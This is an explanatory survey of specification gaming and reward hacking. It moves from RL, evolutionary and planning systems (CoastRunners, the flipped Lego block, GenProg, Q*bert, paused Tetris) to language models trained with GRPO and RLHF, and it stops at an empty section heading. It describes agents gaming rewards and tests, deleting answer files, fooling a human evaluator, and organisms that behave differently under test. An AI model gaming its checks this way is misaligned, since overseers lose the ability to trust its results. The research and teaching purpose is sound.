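# Specification gaming in reinforcement learning agents without a persona, and how far it carries over to language models

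## What specification gaming is, and what sets agents trained from scratch apart

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without producing the outcome the designer wanted. The best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. In one, a racing boat circled for points instead of finishing its race. The program steering the boat started from random numbers and learned only from its score. It had no training on text and no character that could explain its behaviour.

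Language models game their objectives too. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models, each pair before and after training that included reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Unlike a boat-racing program, a language model can play characters, so another possible explanation is that training brought out a bad character. But the boat-racing program gamed its reward without having a character, so a language model may not need a bad one to do the same.

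The boat example shows that gaming does not require a bad character, but character may still play a part when a language model does it. To find out how far the example carries over, we have to work out what in the game agent's situation produced the gaming, and then check whether language models are in the same situation.

### The reinforcement learning loop

The agent chooses actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them. At each step $t$, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state $s_t$ (in a video game, the pixels on the screen), and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and sends back a number, the reward $r_t$. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions. In modern systems it is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$.

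The aim, as *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states it, is a policy that maximises the expected return, meaning the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point today.

Learning means changing $\theta$. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, describes several families of methods. The easiest to follow is policy gradient, which moves the weights directly uphill on expected return. In its basic form the agent plays an episode, adds up the return, and applies this update for each action it took:

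$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The step size $\eta$ is small, and the baseline $b$ is roughly the return the agent usually gets. Actions from a better-than-usual episode therefore become more likely, and actions from a worse one become less likely. The formula doesn't account for why the return was high, so good driving and driving in circles get the same reinforcement if their returns match.

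### Two objectives, one number

Training nearly always maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for the intended objective. The intended objective is what the designer wants, and nobody may ever have written it down as a number. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, defined specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and most later work uses this definition. In their example, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it earned that reward by flipping the block over.

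For language models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues turn this into a two-part test. An action counts if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on some evaluation function. They also note that "reward hacking" sometimes means any exploitation of an evaluator and sometimes only exploitation during training. The narrower meaning is more helpful. In that sense, reward hacking is specification gaming that a policy learns from its training reward.

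Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the gap between the two objectives into mathematics. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy under each. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

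Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic, worth 1 to the owner, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is no longer hackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The robot may never clean the kitchen, but no increase in its score can leave the owner worse off.

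But the guarantee can fail if the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans anything else, so it scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy cleans the attic half the time and always cleans the kitchen, so it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy then ranks the first policy higher, although its true reward is lower.

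*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, counting a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. This works well where a sensible baseline exists, as it does for a language model that could already answer questions. For an agent that starts from random weights, the obvious baseline is random behaviour, and an exploit might well earn a higher true reward than that and so not count as reward hacking. Krakovna's definition is easier to apply to both kinds of system.

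### What does not count as gaming

A simulated robot that waters plants in a greenhouse might earn a point for every pot whose moisture sensor reads wet at the end of the day. If it learns to drip water onto the sensors and leave the soil dry, it is gaming the specification, because it earns full points while the plants die.

Suppose instead that the robot spends the day bumping into a wall and never finds the tap. The plants die here too, but the robot scores zero. It has failed to learn, whereas gaming the reward would take some competence. A common cause of this failure is what Murphy calls sparse reward, where almost every state and action earns no reward, so the agent rarely gets any feedback. This can happen even when the reward is correct.

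The robot might instead open the roof just before a rainstorm, so that every pot gets soaked. The designer didn't plan this but is delighted. Krakovna and colleagues give a real example, Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which surprised human experts. They place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block on a single spectrum, and they concede that there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. In both cases the search found a high-scoring option that the designer had not thought of. The two differ only in whether the designer wanted the result, which the reward does not specify.

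Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, is harder to distinguish from specification gaming. Suppose we fix the greenhouse reward so that it measures the soil itself, but the dry pots always stand by the window during training. The robot learns to water whatever stands by the window. In a greenhouse where the dry pots are at the back, it overwaters the plants by the window.

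*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this failure in CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran capably to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

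Specification gaming earns an agent reward, whereas goal misgeneralisation loses it reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had learned to follow an expert partner through a sequence of targets. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the targets in the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated penalties. They add that their definition does not require the system to have an inner representation of a goal, or a "desire" to pursue it. Specification gaming is also defined by behaviour, so applying either term to a language model makes no claim about its character.

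### How a language model is made

A language model's weights also start out random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, but the model goes through much more training before it receives any reward. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document.

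Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that, to predict text well, a language model must do arithmetic when it continues a worked multiplication, and must represent what each character believes and wants when it continues a story about two colleagues after the same job. A persona is a character, with traits, beliefs and aims, that a language model can simulate. It may be a real person, an invented one or an AI. In post-training, developers adjust the model's weights using dialogues between a user and one persona, the Assistant, to bring its replies closer to what the developers prefer. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage mostly selects and refines a character that the model could already simulate after pretraining.

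For language models, reinforcement learning usually happens during post-training, and the loop is the same. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward typically comes once, at the end. A grader supplies the reward, and its score is a proxy for what the developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and that model's output becomes the reward. For mathematics and code, the grader is often a program that checks the answer or runs tests.

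In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often about eight. The training program scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's weight, which applies to every token in it. If two of eight programs pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, the passing programs receive a weight of about +1.73 and the failing ones about −0.58. A program that passes by solving the problem and one that passes by merely recognising the test inputs get the same weight.

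Language models differ from agents trained from scratch in two ways. First, developers commonly add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, because without it, Murphy notes, training can overfit to the reward function. A game agent with random weights has no reference worth staying close to. Second, the starting policy seems to shape what reinforcement learning can teach. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning straight from a base model, the model began to check and revise its own reasoning. Murphy reports a consensus that the base model had already picked up such patterns from its training text and that reinforcement learning amplified them, although many observers credited the reward. If so, pretraining probably also influences which exploits a language model tries, but this is an inference that the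 R1-Zero results don't test.

### Five features to examine

"From scratch" is a less clear-cut category in practice than in theory. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning tabula rasa, without previously learned knowledge, as the prevalent workflow in research but the exception in large systems. AlphaGo's policy was first trained to imitate human games. OpenAI carried the weights of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, through ten months of redesigns to avoid restarting training. An agent can therefore have prior training without having a persona, as AlphaGo did.

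An agent that really does start from nothing has five features that might explain its gaming:

- **A narrow reward.** The score tracks one or two quantities and ignores the rest of what the designer cares about.
- **An exploitable environment.** A bug or loophole lets the score rise without the task getting done. Simulators are notorious for this, but Krakovna and colleagues note that a real traffic system could fail in the same way if its designers wrongly assumed that the routing software had no vulnerabilities.
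- **A random starting policy.** The agent's early attempts are noise, with no lean towards the solution the designer had in mind.
- **No pretraining.** The agent brings no knowledge from elsewhere about races, blocks or anything else.
- **No grasp of the designer's intent.** The agent receives states and rewards, and neither carries an explanation of what the task is for.

Unlike an agent trained from scratch, a language model is pretrained before reinforcement learning begins, so it can already write sensible answers and process instructions in plain language. Evidence is needed to show whether its rewards are less narrow or its environments have fewer loopholes.

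### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Claims that gaming is inevitable run together three different things.

The weakest claim, that an exploit exists, has strong mathematical support. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Almost no real proxy meets either condition. For a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist. Skalse and colleagues also deliberately make no assumptions about the path training takes. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

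Whether training finds an exploit depends on where the policy starts, what it happens to try and how good the algorithm is. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may discover an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. An environment that looked safe may therefore turn out to be unsafe when the algorithm improves.

The strongest claim is that an agent will keep using an exploit once it finds one in training. This holds only if the exploit scores higher than anything else the agent tries and the designers don't change the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains how models find and keep exploits, saying that they lock into locally rewarding strategies before they discover the safe one. It also calls reward hacking "a structural consequence" of optimising proxies with capable models, which sounds more like a claim that exploits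 exist.

Training sometimes corrects a bad policy. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which regrew more slowly as fewer were left. It got good at chopping, cleared nearly all the trees, and earned almost nothing for a long stretch before it learned to leave enough standing. The reward was correct, so the bad policy eventually reduced the agent's return. An exploit of a flawed reward keeps earning reward, so training updates don't steer the agent away from it.

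## The classic cases: boats, simulators and game glitches

The same few cases come up repeatedly in discussions of specification gaming, such as the racing boat, the flipped Lego block and a Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing. In each, the designers wrongly assumed that a high score would mean the task was done. Sometimes the reward measured something other than the task, and sometimes a fault in the simulator allowed a move that should have been impossible. In other cases, the designers did check for the right result, but the agent could pass the check without producing it.

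Some of the systems that gamed their objectives were reinforcement learning agents, but others came out of evolutionary search or planned their moves without learning a policy, so the cause can't be unique to reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that counted the wrong thing

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the others, but they earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

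Clark and Amodei's agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally. Clark and Amodei call it a reinforcement learning agent but don't name the algorithm.

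The AI Incident Database lists this case as a specification failure in *Incident 65*, which cites only the OpenAI post. An automatic classifier has also filed it under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". That label implies that the agent had a motive, but nothing in the post supports this. Circling earned more points than racing, and training reinforces behaviour that earns more points.

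A much older bicycle agent fell into a similar loop. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa, an algorithm that learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent that learned to balance a bicycle by turning the handlebars and shifting its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

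Riding to a goal was harder, because the agent had to steer towards it while balancing. To speed up learning, the researchers added a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to the real goal. Later papers on reward shaping recount that the agent rode in a loop and collected the extra reward repeatedly. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards that are not potential-based, which roughly means that an agent can gain extra reward by going in a circle.

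Randløv had written that the person training an agent never needs to know the right action and only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid. The loop shows that specifying those states can take a lot of work.

Evolutionary search has produced many cases of the same kind. An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate designs with random changes, scores each copy with a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use these algorithms.

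In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with body and controller evolving together. He measured fitness on land as a creature's average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like crawling, but the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. He stopped this by giving each creature time to settle before the measurement began.

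Peter Krcah had more trouble when he later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tower that scored well without moving. So he changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the next creatures exploited this score too, and did almost ten times better. Each was a long thin pole with a heavy head. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head-first, which swung the foot high into the air.

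### Simulators that allowed the impossible

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward, so the hiders had time to prepare. The researchers trained the agents through self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used policy-gradient method.

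No reward mentioned the boxes or ramps, but competition brought them into use:

- At first the hiders simply ran away and the seekers chased them.
- After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them in place to make shelters.
- Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to climb in over ramps.
- Within a further 10 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

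The researchers expected no further strategies after this one. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and "surf" it to the shelter. Unlike a person standing on a crate, an agent could move the box beneath it, because the simulator's movement action applied a force to the agent's body even when it wasn't touching the ground, and any box it was gripping moved with it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter. Their reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

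Whether box surfing counts as gaming depends on what the designers wanted. Baker and colleagues wanted to see what strategies competition would produce, and they reported surfing as one of six stages of progress. Someone training real search robots would have called it a failure, since no real robot could do it.

Lehman and colleagues report several cases in which evolutionary search exploited faults in a simulator. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, his simulator calculated motion with a simple approximation whose errors built up at high speeds. Some creatures twitched small body parts very fast, and the accumulated error propelled them through the water. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so they sank into the floor between steps, and the force the simulator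 used to push them back out moved them along.

In a case from 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

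Repairing the simulator usually helped. Sims's creatures then evolved many ways of moving that broke no physical laws. But a repair did not help William Punch, who worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed every atom at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. After they corrected the model, the search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

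### Checks that an agent could pass without doing the task

The flipped Lego block comes from a DeepMind project. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to grasp one block and stack it on another. Their algorithm extended Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, a method that learns to estimate the value of actions and can reuse stored experience many times. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the height of the red block's bottom face counted toward the reward only when the agent was not touching the block.

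The reward looks sensible, because a red block sitting on a blue one has its bottom face one block-height above the table. But so does a red block lying upside down on the table, and flipping a block is much easier than stacking it. Both this reward and the CoastRunners score could be called faulty, but the CoastRunners score did not measure whether the boat finished, whereas the designers here tried to detect a stacked block and picked a measurement that an unstacked one could match. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Popov and colleagues did eventually get policies that grasped and stacked reliably in simulation.

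Clark and Amodei had suggested a different remedy. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the CoastRunners boat from going in circles. The following year, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for learning a reward from such feedback, but one of their own agents gamed it.

Their method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the person compares short clips of the agent's behaviour instead of written answers. Call the learned reward function $\hat r$. *B-Pref* (2021), a later benchmark for methods of this kind, gives the formula for the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 0:

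$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

If the learned rewards add up to 2 in clip 1 and 1 in clip 0, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is about 0.73. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these predictions fit the person's choices, and the agent then maximises $\hat r$.

In the grasping task, the agent was supposed to take hold of an object. According to Krakovna and colleagues, it learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping. They say it learned to "fool" the evaluator. The word fits the effect on the person, but the method doesn't require the agent to represent a viewer. If the evaluator prefers clips of a hovering hand, $\hat r$ rises for hovering and the agent does more of it. The formula leaves out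 any systematic bias in the person's judgements, a weakness that *B-Pref* points out. A single camera angle produces such a bias, since the viewer makes the same mistake every time.

Automatic tests can be just as easy to game. GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs, and its fitness function is the number of tests a repaired program passes. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. When researchers limited how much processor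 time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Developers now use similar tests to grade code from language models.

Charles Ofria's experiment in the same collection looks even more like deception. He was studying small programs that copied themselves and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to climb. The test environment always presented the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying. Ofria made the inputs random, but the programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

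These organisms stopped copying themselves during a test and started again afterwards, without any awareness of being tested. Only mutants that happened to respond to the test inputs this way survived.

### Glitches in video games

Q\*bert is an arcade game in which the player hops around a set of platforms and avoids enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s on Q\*bert and seven other Atari games. Their network had about 1.7 million weights, which started at random values. In each round, the algorithm made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's weights, let every copy play the game, and replaced the network with a weighted average of the 50 copies with the highest in-game scores.

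The search found two unusual ways to play. In the first, the agent collected some points and then, instead of trying to finish the level, waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat the cycle indefinitely. The fault is in the reward, as it was with the boat in the lagoon.

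The other exploit used a bug in the game. The agent completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the agent scored nearly a million points within the time limit. The same network managed this in only some of its games, and 22 of 30 test games ended with a low score. The run's average was 263,242 points, about what one would expect if the other eight games each scored near a million.

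Tom Murphy (not the Murphy who wrote the overview of reinforcement learning) reported the Tetris case in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013). He published the paper at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, with a disclaimer that the work was "100% real".

Tom Murphy's program built its objective from a short recording of his own play, with no reward from the game. It looked through the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that generally went up as he played, such as the score or the position in the level, and combined them. A second program then played the game using search, without training a policy. It ran the game on an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and restore its state. It tried dozens of short sequences of button presses, simulated possible futures after each, and chose the sequence that did best on the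 objective.

In Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces as quickly as it could. Murphy calls its placements worse than random, and it didn't complete a single line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

Murphy's explanation comes from Bubble Bobble, another game where the program used the pause button. Some memory values, such as the position in the music, probably keep rising during a pause, so the program counts a paused game as modest progress. Pausing helped in Bubble Bobble because the program waited about a thousand frames until its random simulations found a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. The program exploited the same weakness in its objective in Tetris, but there it paused instead of continuing to play.

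### What the different kinds of search have in common

The table sorts the main cases by what was at fault and by the method that found the exploit.

| Fault | Reinforcement learning | Evolutionary search | Planning in an emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The racing boat; the looping bicycle | Sims's falling towers; Q\*bert's extra-life cycle | Tetris pieces stacked for quick points |
| Simulator or game | Box surfing | Twitching swimmers; the zero-force landing; Q\*bert's blinking platforms | Mario's stomp from below |
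| Check | The flipped block; the hovering hand | GenProg's deleted files; Ofria's organisms | Paused Tetris |

Tom Murphy's program also exploited the way Super Mario Bros. detects stomps. The game counts any contact with an enemy while Mario is moving downwards as a stomp, even if the enemy is above him, and the program used this to bounce upwards off one overhead.

Every cell of the table has an entry. Gaming requires neither gradient training nor a learned habit, since GenProg doesn't apply policy-gradient updates and Murphy's planner doesn't learn from experience which actions to prefer. All three methods have a score that can rise without the task getting done, and a search that tries many options and keeps those with the highest scores. This points more clearly to narrow rewards and exploitable environments than to the other features that might explain gaming in agents trained from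 scratch.

The cases are much weaker evidence about the other candidates. Almost none of these systems had prior training or information about what their designers wanted, so we can't tell from them whether either would have helped. Murphy's planner is a partial exception. It built its sequences of button presses from fragments of a recording of his own play, and its objective came from the same recording. He had pressed the start button to get through the menus, and that button also pauses the game, so the move that became the exploit came from human play. This is some evidence that a search can game its objective without starting from random behaviour, although a short recording of button presses is very different from pretraining on text.

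Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that evolution strategies behave quite differently from conventional reinforcement learning, exploiting the environment in some games and getting stuck on poor strategies in others. A policy-gradient agent might never have come across the blinking platforms that evolution strategies found in Q\*bert.

### Anecdotes without a denominator

These cases don't show how often gaming happens, because the well-known collections list only agents that gamed their objectives. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many agents had the chance.

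Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in their field and chose 32 "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. They were looking for surprises of any kind, so alongside gaming the collection includes results that exceeded expectations or resembled something in nature. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020, partly by merging older lists. Some cases appear in more than one source, so adding the totals would count them twice. Q\*bert, for example, appears both in its own paper and in the evolutionary collection by Lehman and colleagues.

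It isn't clear whether such collections overstate or understate how common gaming is. Agents that do what their designers wanted don't make funny stories, so they get left out, which makes gaming look more common. But Lehman and colleagues report that most unexpected results in their field are never published, because researchers treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug and carry on. These stories are passed on by word of mouth, so an unknown number of cases are missing from the collections.

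The CoastRunners post could have supplied a denominator, since the game belonged to a benchmark of several racing games, but it gives no results for the others. A few studies do report everything they tried. Murphy describes all seven of the games on which he ran his program:

- In Tetris and Bubble Bobble, it paused to avoid losing.
- In Super Mario Bros., it exploited a bug but also made real progress through the levels.
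- In Pac-Man, Adventure Island and The Karate Kid, it played oddly, with mixed success, and eventually lost.
- In Color a Dinosaur, there was no objective to game.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran their algorithm three times on each of eight games. Clear exploits appeared in Q\*bert. In the main comparison, which also included three runs of a different evolution strategy, only one of the six longer Q\*bert runs had an average score high enough to suggest the blinking-platform bug. In Alien, the agent went after an item that made it invincible, then waited where enemies appeared and killed them for points, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. More ordinary failures were also common. In most Seaquest runs, the submarine dived to the bottom, fired left and right and ran out of oxygen. In Enduro, the car stayed in the middle of the road and bounced off its rivals. The researchers describe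 these behaviours from watching the agents play, not from a systematic count of exploits, so the results give only a partial idea of how often exploits occur.

Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in five of nine experimental settings, which is a firmer fraction. But all nine settings had flawed proxy rewards, so the experiment measures how often a flawed reward leads to gaming, not how many rewards are flawed.

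Some agents have also surprised their designers by playing well. Randløv recounts how Gerald Tesauro trained a backgammon agent by having it play more than a million games against itself. By 1995 it was close to expert level, and it played one opening position differently from the experts. When people worked out the probabilities, they found that the agent's move was better than the experts'. AlphaGo's Move 37 was a similar welcome surprise.

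## Narrow rewards: when the unintended behaviour scores higher

An agent that goes in circles for points may be earning the most reward possible. Reinforcement learning searches for an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible expected return, and simple arithmetic shows that this policy can be a loop.

### When circling beats finishing

In an invented boat race, reaching the finish line takes 200 steps, earns 100 points and ends the episode. A ring of buoys beside the start gives 3 points every 10 steps for as long as the boat keeps circling. The designer compares 100 points with 3 and assumes the boat will race to the finish.

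The discounted returns are

$$G_{\text{finish}} = 100\,\gamma^{200} \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\text{loop}} = 3\gamma^{10} + 3\gamma^{20} + \dots = \frac{3\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a prize 200 steps away shrinks to 13% of its full value, so finishing is worth about 13, while looping is worth about 28. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 makes the problem worse. Finishing is then worth about 82, but looping is worth about 298 because hundreds of later laps now count too.

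A large enough finishing bonus can fix this. The bonus would have to exceed about 212 points at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 364 at 0.999. The original 100 is too small at every discount factor, because even at the most favourable value, roughly 0.995, the bonus would have to be about 159. With no discounting, the loop's total reward grows without limit, so no finite bonus is enough.

A time limit also helps only in some cases. Suppose the episode stops at step 200, which leaves just enough time to finish. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the loop is now worth about 54, so racing is worth more. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the loop is still worth about 25, more than the 13 for finishing. With a limit of 300 steps and $\gamma = 0.999$, the boat does best by circling for 100 steps and then racing to the line, for a total of about 102. It completes the race, but 100 steps later than it could have.

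The agent is the same in all of these versions. The designer's numbers determine which policy is optimal, but it is hard to tell which one just by looking at the numbers. The CoastRunners boat also earned more by circling than by racing, although nobody showed that its loop was optimal.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Shaping rewards can create loops that the original reward didn't favour, as when they sent Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle in circles. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines shaping rewards written by language models, warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delay the finish. Giving a bonus only once per milestone stops it from piling up, but can still change which route is best.

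Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that avoids both problems. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to the goal. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Moving to a state of higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty. Without discounting, an agent that visits states with potentials 0, 5 and 8 in turn and then returns to the first receives 5, 3 and −8, which sum to zero. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) develop potential-based shaping from the requirement that the bonuses around any cycle sum to zero.

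With discounting, the cancellation works over the whole episode. Adding up the bonuses for $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't influence where it starts.

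Suppose the potential in the boat race is minus the number of steps left to the finish line, so it is −200 at the start and 0 at the line. The discounted bonuses then total 200 for a boat that finishes and for one that circles forever, though the circling boat collects them over a longer time. Because the bonus raises every policy's return by the same amount, it doesn't change which policy is best.

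Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Krakovna and colleagues explain CoastRunners this way, treating the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

If the bonus doesn't change the optimal policy, it can only help by making that policy easier to find. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows how this works for agents that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the reward that will follow each action in each state. An agent with the bonus makes the same updates as an agent that has no bonus but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. Shaping of this kind therefore acts like a small amount of prior knowledge.

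But reaching an optimum sooner doesn't help if the optimum is bad. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained an agent on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The agent could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward counted the squares that a cheap sensor registered as clean, while the true reward counted deliveries to the bin. Potential-based bonuses guided the agent towards the nearest dirt. After 500 episodes, it scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy but delivered no dirt to the bin.

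The proxy rewarded covering dirt about as much as delivering it. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered the dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy, and one that delivered it averaged 23.9. When Osei added a penalty for covering dirt or ending an episode with dirt still in hand, a new agent also scored 23 but made two deliveries. That agent had trained for longer and had learned partly from demonstrations of the intended behaviour, so the penalty may not fully explain the change. Osei also had to know about both exploits to write the penalty.

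### Why almost every proxy is hackable

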